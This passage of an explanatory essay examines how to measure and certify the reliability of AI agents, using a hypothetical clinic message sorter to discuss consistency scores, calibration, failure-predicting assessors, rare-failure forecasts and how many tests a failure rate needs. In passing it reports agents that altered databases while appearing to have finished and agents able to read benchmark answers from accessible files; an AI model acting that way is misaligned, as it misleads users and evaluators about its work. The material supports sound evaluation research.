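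Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures only whether the outcomes agree. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists scores averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate of the 15 agents solved 16.7% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent solved 71.1% but had a consistency of 0.71, so a buyer comparing the two on consistency alone would choose the less accurate one.

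The formula also flatters agents when there are few runs. Suppose an agent solves a task exactly half the time, so that its true consistency is 0. In five runs it will succeed five times or not at all in 2 cases out of 32, which scores 1. It will succeed once or four times in 10 cases out of 32, which scores 0.36, and two or three times in the other 20, which scores 0.04. The average is

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

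With five runs, an agent that is as inconsistent as possible still gets 0.2. With 20 runs, it would get 0.05. A standard could correct for this by multiplying the average score by the number of runs, subtracting 1, and dividing the result by the number of runs minus 1. This would turn the 0.2 into 0 and lower the 0.71 in the tracker to about 0.64. A certificate would at least have to state the number of runs.

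Another way to score repeated runs is to count only the tasks that an agent solves every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving each task on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its score over eight runs is still 90%. Its failures are easier to manage in daily use because its owner can identify the tenth task and give it to a person.

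Recent models fall between these extremes and differ considerably. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried each task 20 times, and software checked the final state of the database, including whether the model had changed anything it shouldn't have.

| Model | Success per run | Success on all 20 runs |
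|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row about three times in 10,000. It actually solved 47.5% of the tasks every time, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. In many failed attempts, the agent changed the database and appeared to have finished, so a user reading its last message would often not have noticed the failure.

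*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on tasks written by experts, found a similar difference between two leading models. Over five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would choose Claude Opus 5.5, but someone who gets only one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra. The study also shows that a steady average score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most of all the models, but the changes cancelled out, so its average was the steadiest, staying within 0.4 points from run to run. A sorter could likewise have the same error rate every week while misplacing different patients' messages.

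### Rewording and broken tools

The agents mostly handled faulty tools and altered data formats well, but they handled rewording less well. Their scores for rewording, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across the 15 agents. On τ-bench, rewording had little effect on most of the leading models, perhaps because an airline agent can take only a limited number of actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search. A clinic's patients all write differently, so robustness to rewording is probably the most relevant robustness metric for the sorter.

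The high scores for faults may overstate how well the agents handle them. The test software triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the code outline that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software itself then retries the call up to three times, with successive chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of cases. If the real code works the same way, an agent encounters failures in only about 2% of its calls.

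It is also hard to reword a task without changing it. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A supposedly equivalent version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. A certifier would need people to check the reworded versions before using them.

Each robustness score is the accuracy under altered conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. The score doesn't show changed labels when new errors and new correct answers cancel out. Suppose the sorter gets 900 of 1,000 tidy messages right. After someone adds typing errors, it still gets 900 right, but 50 that were right are now wrong and 50 that were wrong are now right. Its robustness score is 1. The clinic would want to know about the 100 messages whose labels changed, and a second laboratory could count them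 just as easily.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

Suppose two sorters each label ten messages and get seven right. Sorter A reports 70% confidence every time. Sorter B reports 90% for the seven it gets right and 40% for the three it gets wrong.

| | Sorter A | Sorter B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| Discrimination | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Brier score | 0.790 | 0.945 |

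Calibration compares stated confidence with the actual success rate. Sorter A is perfectly calibrated because it reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Sorter B is always right when it reports 90%, a gap of 10 points, and always wrong when it reports 40%, a gap of 40 points. Weighted by the share of messages at each confidence level, Sorter B's average gap is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19. Its calibration score is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.

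To measure discrimination, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. For Sorter B, the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair. Sorter A gives all its answers the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and it does no better than guessing.

The Brier score reflects both. For each message, it squares the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For sorter B that gives 0.01 seven times and 0.16 three times, an average of 0.055. This average is the usual Brier score, and lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1, so higher is better in their version.

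Sorter B is worse calibrated but far more useful, because a nurse could recheck everything below 50% and catch all three mistakes. With Sorter A, she would know only that about three of the ten are wrong. Real agents have improved more in calibration than in discrimination, which would help her more. Calibration got noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. Even on τ-bench, discarding the least confident answers hardly raised accuracy for most of the 15 agents.

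Even the improvement in Brier scores is partly an effect of higher accuracy. An agent that always stated its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.761 at GPT-5.2's accuracy on the airline tasks and 0.837 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, worse than this constant guess, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, only slightly better. Higher accuracy alone would have produced about half of the rise between them. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one is not entirely so. A certificate could account for this by reporting the constant guess's score next to the system's own.

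The agents rated themselves after finishing, in answer to a set question, because that is the only method available to ordinary users of commercial models. The same model might also give different figures if asked differently.

### How good the instruments are

Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Faulty tasks distort calibration as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration improved markedly on the clean tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably change.

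The tracker reports that agents taking GAIA could find the answers in a folder they had access to or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and could identify the benchmark from file names. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. They also added a missing component, because without it agents failed every task with an Excel file, and those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent behaviour.

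Safety is the least dependably measured of the four dimensions, because another language model, GPT-4o, read the records and decided which rules the agent had broken and how badly. In the judge's instructions, a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 is "high", with leaks of personal data as an example, but in the formula the same scores are medium and get half weight. Different cut-offs would change the results. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as a judge introduces its own reliability problems.

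They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls when it acts. Changing the scaffold can change the result a lot. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that a different scaffold and corrections to the grading raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark so much that the researchers declared the benchmark solved.

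Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured this more systematically by giving agents four scientific tasks in 432 set-ups each and running every set-up five times. The set-ups varied the information, time, instructions and model size. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others did not. The information an agent received affected its results more than model size did. Average outcome consistency ranged from 0.73 on one task to 0.99 on another. A consistency score for a model therefore means little without the task and the set-up. For the sorter, the laboratory would have to test the whole product.

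### Which measures two laboratories could reproduce

The researchers who developed these metrics have published two versions of some of them. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a page on the project's website, differs from the paper in at least four places.

| Metric | In the paper | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency, four successes in five | 0.36 | 0 |
| Discrimination, if every confidence figure is the same | 0, by the printed formula | 0.5 |
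| Types of action | Uses a standard measure of difference between distributions | Uses its square root |
| Resources | Successful runs only | All runs |

The first difference comes from a mistake in an early version of the paper. The old formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs weren't unanimous, until four readers pointed out the error. None of these discrepancies matters much to research, but two laboratories using different versions could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

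Several of the metrics look ready for a certifier, provided everyone uses the same version of each. Two laboratories should get similar figures for outcome consistency if they use the same tasks, set-up and number of runs, and if software judges success, for example by checking a database. Measurements of robustness to rewording and changed formats are reproducible once somebody publishes a checked set of altered tasks. Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score all need a fixed question about confidence, and calibration also needs a fixed way of grouping the answers. Comparing the order of actions is simple arithmetic, but it requires the agent's logs. Time and cost are harder to reproduce because they vary with server load. The safety scores would need a judge that both laboratories can run and human-labelled cases to check it against.

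*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has already adopted the metrics for testing agents in finance. It reports each metric separately instead of combining them, and it requires testers to set minimum results before the runs begin so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit the product's results.

These measures still fall short of reliability in the engineering sense, which covers a stated period and stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that nobody can yet say what counts as a failure for a general-purpose agent or what tasks and conditions it will face, and they offer their metrics as a working substitute. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take a stricter view in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence,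 and that a failure rate is specific to the version of the measurement as well as to the model. A claim about a general-purpose agent can't easily meet these requirements, but a claim about the message sorter could, since the sorter has one job and three possible outputs.

### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

A sceptic could argue that all these metrics will matter only temporarily. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence is justified for every answer it gives, so developers might do better to work on accuracy and let reliability follow.

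Rabanser and colleagues answer that this holds only as accuracy approaches 100%, and current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to persist because researchers keep making benchmarks harder as models improve. When accuracy is imperfect, two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. One might fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify, while the other fails on a different set each time.

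*ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows that a buyer who compares coding models only on accuracy can choose the less consistent one. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%, but GPT-6 Astra more often got full marks on all five runs of a task.

The sceptic has a stronger objection to the headline claim that reliability lags behind accuracy, because it compares two different scales. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and most of the agents already scored above 0.9 on it, so the overall score couldn't have risen as fast as accuracy did.

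The objection also gets stronger as the required accuracy goes up. If a certificate required the sorter to misplace no more than one urgent message in 500, any sorter that passed would score at least 0.99 for outcome consistency on those messages, and measuring consistency separately would add almost nothing. Robustness to rewording would still need its own test, because a sorter that stays within the limit on neatly typed messages could exceed it on messages patients write on their phones late at night.

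## Whether others can predict where a model will fail

A nurse could work safely with a message sorter that misplaces one urgent message in fifty if she knew beforehand which messages to read herself. "Predictable" can mean that people can foresee a system's failures in this way, but it can also mean that its output is repeatable or that a model can predict its own errors. A system with repeatable output can make the same mistake every time. A model's stated confidence is often too high, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested, with reasoning switched off, overestimated its chances of success before attempting a coding task. It would therefore help if a nurse, a laboratory or a second piece of software could predict the failures instead.

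### Easy questions that models get wrong

People usually predict failure from difficulty. Anyone who can add 50-digit numbers can surely add 3913 and 92, and people naturally expect the same of a language model. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested this expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks such as alphabetizing a patient's drugs. The study scored each question from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong, and gave it to the models in 15 wordings.

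The models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be hard, but in almost every area they also made mistakes on easy ones. Every LLaMA model got fewer than 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question or produced something useless.

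In a second study, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they could tell were hard. Only easy additions and a fair range of anagrams came close to being safe, meaning that the model rarely erred and people usually noticed when it did. Most participants were not experts. The study also left out models that reason at length or use tools, so its figures are out of date.

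Newer models rarely fail an easy question on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. Individual people did worse, answering 90.8% correctly without tools when given the original question from each family. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, those five models succeeded on 85.8% of families on average.

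If a model made mistakes at random on 3% of tries, it would complete 16 tries without a mistake only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families of questions, which makes them easier to foresee. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. These figures are a poor guide to failure rates in daily use, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had already failed.

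Models do far worse on some visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The models mostly solved different puzzles, so one model's successes were a poor predictor of another's. A sorter that reads only text avoids this weakness, but one that also processes photographs of rashes might not.

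### Rating questions and models on the same scales

An assessor is a model that estimates whether another model will succeed at a task before that model attempts it. To build one, a laboratory collects tasks that the other model has attempted, records which it got right, and trains the assessor to predict the result from the task alone. The assessor needs no access to the other model's internals, unlike the method in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success from a model's activations before that model writes anything. *Beyond the high score* (2025) notes two weaknesses: the most effective assessors don't show why they predict a failure, and what an assessor learns depends on the mix of tasks in its training data.

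In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce both weaknesses by describing each question in terms that apply to any task. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning or picking out the relevant information, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. They separately record how hard it is to guess the answer. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale means about a tenth as many people could answer.

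GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample of 900 ratings, its agreement with the consensus of human raters was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than that scale's and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is in effect the level at which it succeeds half the time.

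One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has ability ratings of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, demands only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model gets 90.5% of them right. Questions in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, demand about 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3% right. The ratings explain this difference in scores, which wouldn't be apparent from knowing only that both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning.

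A clinic that allows no more than one misplaced urgent message in 500 needs to know the difficulty level at which the sorter succeeds 99.8% of the time, not half the time. That level is much lower, and it would be hard to locate because the laboratory would see few failures there.

The assessor takes a question's 19 ratings and returns a probability that a particular model will answer it correctly. The usual measure of its success, as with a model's own stated confidence, is discrimination, on which guessing scores 0.5. An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), gives results for each model. For comparison, the last column gives results for an assessor that is a language model the researchers trained on the text of the questions.

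| What the assessor had not seen in training | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 | Rival assessor, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual questions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The ratings thus carry over to new material better than the text does. The assessor's probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, became much harder to predict on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops to gaps in the range of tasks and a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. They expect wider coverage to fix this, which is plausible but untested. Today's models are stronger than o1, so an assessor would probably have even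 fewer failures to learn from.

### How an assessor could set the operating conditions

Zhou and colleagues suggest using assessors to define safe operating areas and to reject queries in advance. For the clinic, a laboratory would rate several thousand past messages on the scales, run the sorter on them, and compare its labels with those of a panel of doctors. It would train an assessor on part of this data and choose a cut-off for the predicted risk of error. Messages above the cut-off would go straight to the nurse, and the sorter would handle the rest. The laboratory would then measure the sorter's error rate on accepted messages that had not been used to train the assessor.

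To see how much this could help, suppose that the sorter would get 200 of 10,000 messages wrong, and that the assessor sends the riskiest 2,000 to the nurse. If its risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the results would be roughly these:

| Discrimination | Errors the nurse receives | Errors left among 8,000 sorted messages | Error rate on sorted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
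| 0.5 (guessing) | 40 | 160 | 2.0% |
| 0.75 | 107 | 93 | 1.2% |
| 0.84 | 140 | 60 | 0.75% |

Even the better assessor leaves 60 errors, so it narrows the operating conditions but does not make them safe by itself. The certificate would have to cover the sorter, the assessor and the cut-off together, since changing any of them changes the error rate. It would also have to state the share of messages that the system refuses, because a system could avoid every error by sending all messages to the nurse.

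The test messages have to come from the actual job. Zhou and colleagues found that MedCalcBench, which is meant to measure medical calculation, mainly distinguishes models by how well they find details in a long text. A good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model will triage messages. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance can vary widely even between prediction tasks on the same dataset. So a sorter that can tell from a message whether a patient smokes may still be bad at judging whether the patient needs help today.

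### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

An assessor learns from failures, but laboratory tests may produce none of the failures that matter most. A clinic that receives 300 messages a day handles more than 100,000 a year, and a test on 1,000 messages could easily miss a mistake that occurs a few times in 100,000.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small test by measuring each query's probability of causing a failure. A message about chest pain that the sorter labels "today" may still have had a 1% chance of being labelled "routine". The laboratory can calculate this chance from the model's probabilities, if it has access to them, or run the message many times and count how often it is labelled "routine".

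Call that chance p. The method first converts it into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let Q(n) be the score that only one message in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against log n:

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

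The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

This means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, one in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of failure and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. With natural logarithms, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing it by a third again gives 3.1. So even if the model made no mistakes in the test, the worst message in 10,000 should have about a 4.6% chance of failure, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

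Even if each of 100,000 messages had only a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. If the operator switches off random sampling, the number of failures is the number of messages for which the model's most likely label is wrong. Jones and colleagues also forecast both kinds of quantity.

They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of failure on the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

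The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. Since 72% of them were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. These large ratios are less alarming given that most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. In a smaller and more realistic test, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

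The prediction depends on the tail keeping its shape, so that the worst message in 100,000 lies on the same line as the worst in 100. Suppose one message in 20,000 is in Welsh, or about five in the first year, and the sorter files nearly all of those under "routine". A test of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores will not reflect them.

### What defeats a forecast

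Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses. Patients change too, and might start dictating messages on their phones or learn which words get a quick reply. An assessor trained on last year's messages could then be wrong about the new kinds of message.

New abilities can cause such a change. Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that early language models were predictably bad at addition, so nobody relied on them for it. Once models could add long numbers, people began to use them as calculators, and occasional errors in simple sums became a problem. If the sorter's maker switches to a model that can also suggest treatments, staff may start asking it for them, and forecasts about sorting won't cover its suggestions.

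A new model also makes old test results less useful. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts coding agents' success by adding separate estimates of the model's ability and the scaffold's ability. This should help when someone combines a familiar model with a familiar scaffold for the first time, but the method does not yet extend to completely new models or scaffolds. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) has published 415,470 results of agents on tasks from 17 benchmarks, which may help others build more general predictors.

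Long chains of actions pose a different difficulty, because a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks without being able to tell which attempts at them will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that labels every attempt at the second task risky has a discrimination of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but does no better than chance within either task.

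They found this pattern in much larger collections of agents' attempts. Software that monitored the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail, though it improved later in the run. Stopping bad runs early saved computation only when the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Yet a predictor by Ge and colleagues, which they cite, scored 0.841 across different programming tasks before the agent had started.

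Knowing which tasks are hard is enough to set operating conditions, because a certificate can exclude those tasks, as it could exclude messages about infants. But if someone plans to start an agent and stop it when it goes wrong, a high score across mixed tasks is not evidence that this will work.

Extrapolating from one task length to another is risky too. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos completed half of the tasks that would take a person up to 16 hours. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a model with that record would complete 80% of tasks lasting about five hours. The paper's estimate for models since GPT-4 implies only about three hours. A certifier who assumed a constant failure rate would set the limit on task length too high.

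### Certifying the forecast itself

Supporters of forecasting can reply that a forecast does not have to be right every time to count as evidence. Anyone can check a meteorologist's forecasts, for example, by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A certifier could treat an assessor or a tail forecast in the same way, as an instrument with a known error. One way to express that error is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a range with a stated hit rate.

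A large forecasting error may be acceptable if the margin between the forecast and the requirement is larger. Suppose the clinic allows one failure in 500 and the forecast is one in 50,000. If the forecast is ten times too low, the true rate is one in 5,000, which still meets the requirement. If the forecast were one in 1,000, the same error would mean a true rate of one in 100, which is too high.

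This is a good reply, and it means some claims can be certified now. A laboratory could attest that, of 5,000 messages from a named period, the assessor sent 20% to the nurse, and that these contained 70% of the sorter's errors. A second laboratory could repeat the calculation. The nurse would not have to predict the errors herself, which matters because people in the 2024 study often accepted wrong answers.

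But an instrument's error is known only for conditions in which someone has compared its forecasts with what happened. The tail forecasts have been checked only for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test, all of the same kind. More than a quarter of those forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten, so the margin in the example would not always be enough. The clinic can keep checking the assessor's forecasts against the nurses' corrections, as long as someone also reads a random sample of the messages the sorter marked routine.

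## How much evidence a stated failure rate needs

If a laboratory tests the message sorter on 100 urgent messages and finds no mistakes, the clinic can't assume that mistakes are rare. A sorter that misplaces one urgent message in 50 has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. Forecasts of rare failures, like those of Jones and colleagues, can help estimate failure rates from a small test, but their errors are sometimes very large. Running enough tests is the more dependable way to support a stated failure rate.

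### How many clean tests a claim needs

Call the failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A laboratory that wants 95% confidence chooses n so that a system exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

For small failure rates, this comes to about 3/p. Equivalently, n tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of one failure in 1,000 needs 2,995 tests without a failure, and the clinic's limit of one in 500 needs 1,497.

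A single mistake ruins such a run. If the laboratory wants to allow one, it has to add the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The number of tests then rises to about 4,740 for one in 1,000, or 2,370 for one in 500. The extra tests mostly protect the maker, because a good sorter becomes more likely to pass. A sorter that misplaces one urgent message in 5,000, ten times better than the clinic requires, passes the first plan 74% of the time and the second 92%. A sorter only twice as good as required passes them 22% and 31% of the time, so to be likely to pass, the maker needs a sorter much better than the certificate states.

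The laboratory has to choose its plan before it starts. If it aims for 1,497 clean tests but extends the run to 2,370 after seeing one failure, a sorter exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A confidence level of 95% means that if 20 makers each submitted a sorter exactly at the limit, one would pass on average. It does not mean that a certified sorter has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

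For the clinic, only urgent messages count as tests. If 2% of messages are urgent, the laboratory needs about 75,000 messages to find 1,497 urgent ones. A clinic that receives 300 messages a day would take 250 days to collect that many, and doctors would have to read them all to decide which were urgent. The result would also be an average across all urgent messages. If only 30 of the 1,497 concern elderly patients living alone, a test with no failures supports an upper limit of only about one in ten on the failure rate for those patients.

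### Failure rates in other industries

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces these limits. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) calculate how much failure-free operation would support each limit with 95% confidence.

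| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The clinic's one in 500 would fall within SIL 2. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation from the 61508 Association, equates that level with cutting a risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The comparison is loose because the standard's per-demand figure strictly measures how often a safety function is unavailable, not how often it gives a wrong result.

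The higher levels require far more hours than any test could cover. Three hundred million hours is about 34,000 years. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), is stricter still. A failure that would kill several people should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. Supporting that figure would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

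Aircraft makers reach such figures by multiplying probabilities. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so at least two things have to go wrong together. Suppose one part fails once in a million flight hours, and this is dangerous only if a second part has already failed unnoticed, which is true a thousandth of the time. The combined rate is then one in a billion flight hours, though nobody has observed that many hours. The FAA says numerical analysis alone is generally not enough. For software too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying the design against them.

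IEC 61508 recommends development methods for software but does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine but know of very few that have satisfied assessors.

Neither approach transfers easily to a language model. Development assurance starts from detailed requirements, which a trained network doesn't have. Multiplying failure rates works only if the failures are independent, and Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If two sorters failed independently and each missed one urgent message in 500, both would miss the same message once in 250,000. But if the second sorter missed half of the messages the first one missed, the pair would miss one in 1,000, which is half the rate of a single sorter.

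### When 3,000 tests count as 545

Laboratories can produce tests cheaply by writing a few hundred scenarios and rewording each one several times. But a sorter that recognises one description of a heart attack will probably recognise most of the others, so the rewordings add less than new scenarios would. Survey statisticians correct for this with a simple formula:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

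Here m is the number of tests per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If 3,000 tests consist of 300 scenarios with ten wordings each, and the correlation is 0.5, they count as 3,000/5.5, or about 545 independent tests. If there are no failures, the results support an upper limit of about one failure in 180, rather than the one in 1,000 that 3,000 independent tests would support.

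The laboratory also cannot estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. It has to take the figure from earlier tests that produced failures, or assume the worst and count only the 300 scenarios, which supports a failure-rate limit of one in 100.

This correction can make a large difference. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error (the typical size of the random error in a score) with and without it, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so those 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about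 710 independent ones. On a third benchmark, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

Repeating the same question helps even less. The repeated runs in Rabanser and colleagues' study measure consistency but add no new tasks. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that unlimited repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance in a score, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

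Many evaluators seem to underestimate the uncertainty in their results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

Failures can also cluster in time. Pan and colleagues analysed two years of reports from California on how often self-driving test cars dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent failures would, and once the researchers corrected for this, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. The sorter might likewise fail more often during a fortnight when a new virus with unfamiliar symptoms is spreading, and a test that missed that fortnight would understate its failure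 rate.

### Graders that make mistakes

The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure and raise no false alarms. Doctors can come close to this when the output is a three-way label, but checking longer outputs is slow, so many laboratories use a second language model as the judge.

Suppose the sorter's maker also sells a program that drafts replies to patients, and the requirement allows one dangerous reply in 500. If the judge misses 30% of dangerous replies, the laboratory needs about 2,140 clean results instead of 1,497. That is a tolerable cost, but false alarms are a bigger problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the share of answers a judge accepts is an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if the judge is perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

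true accuracy = (share accepted + share of bad replies rejected − 1) / (share of good replies accepted + share of bad replies rejected − 1)

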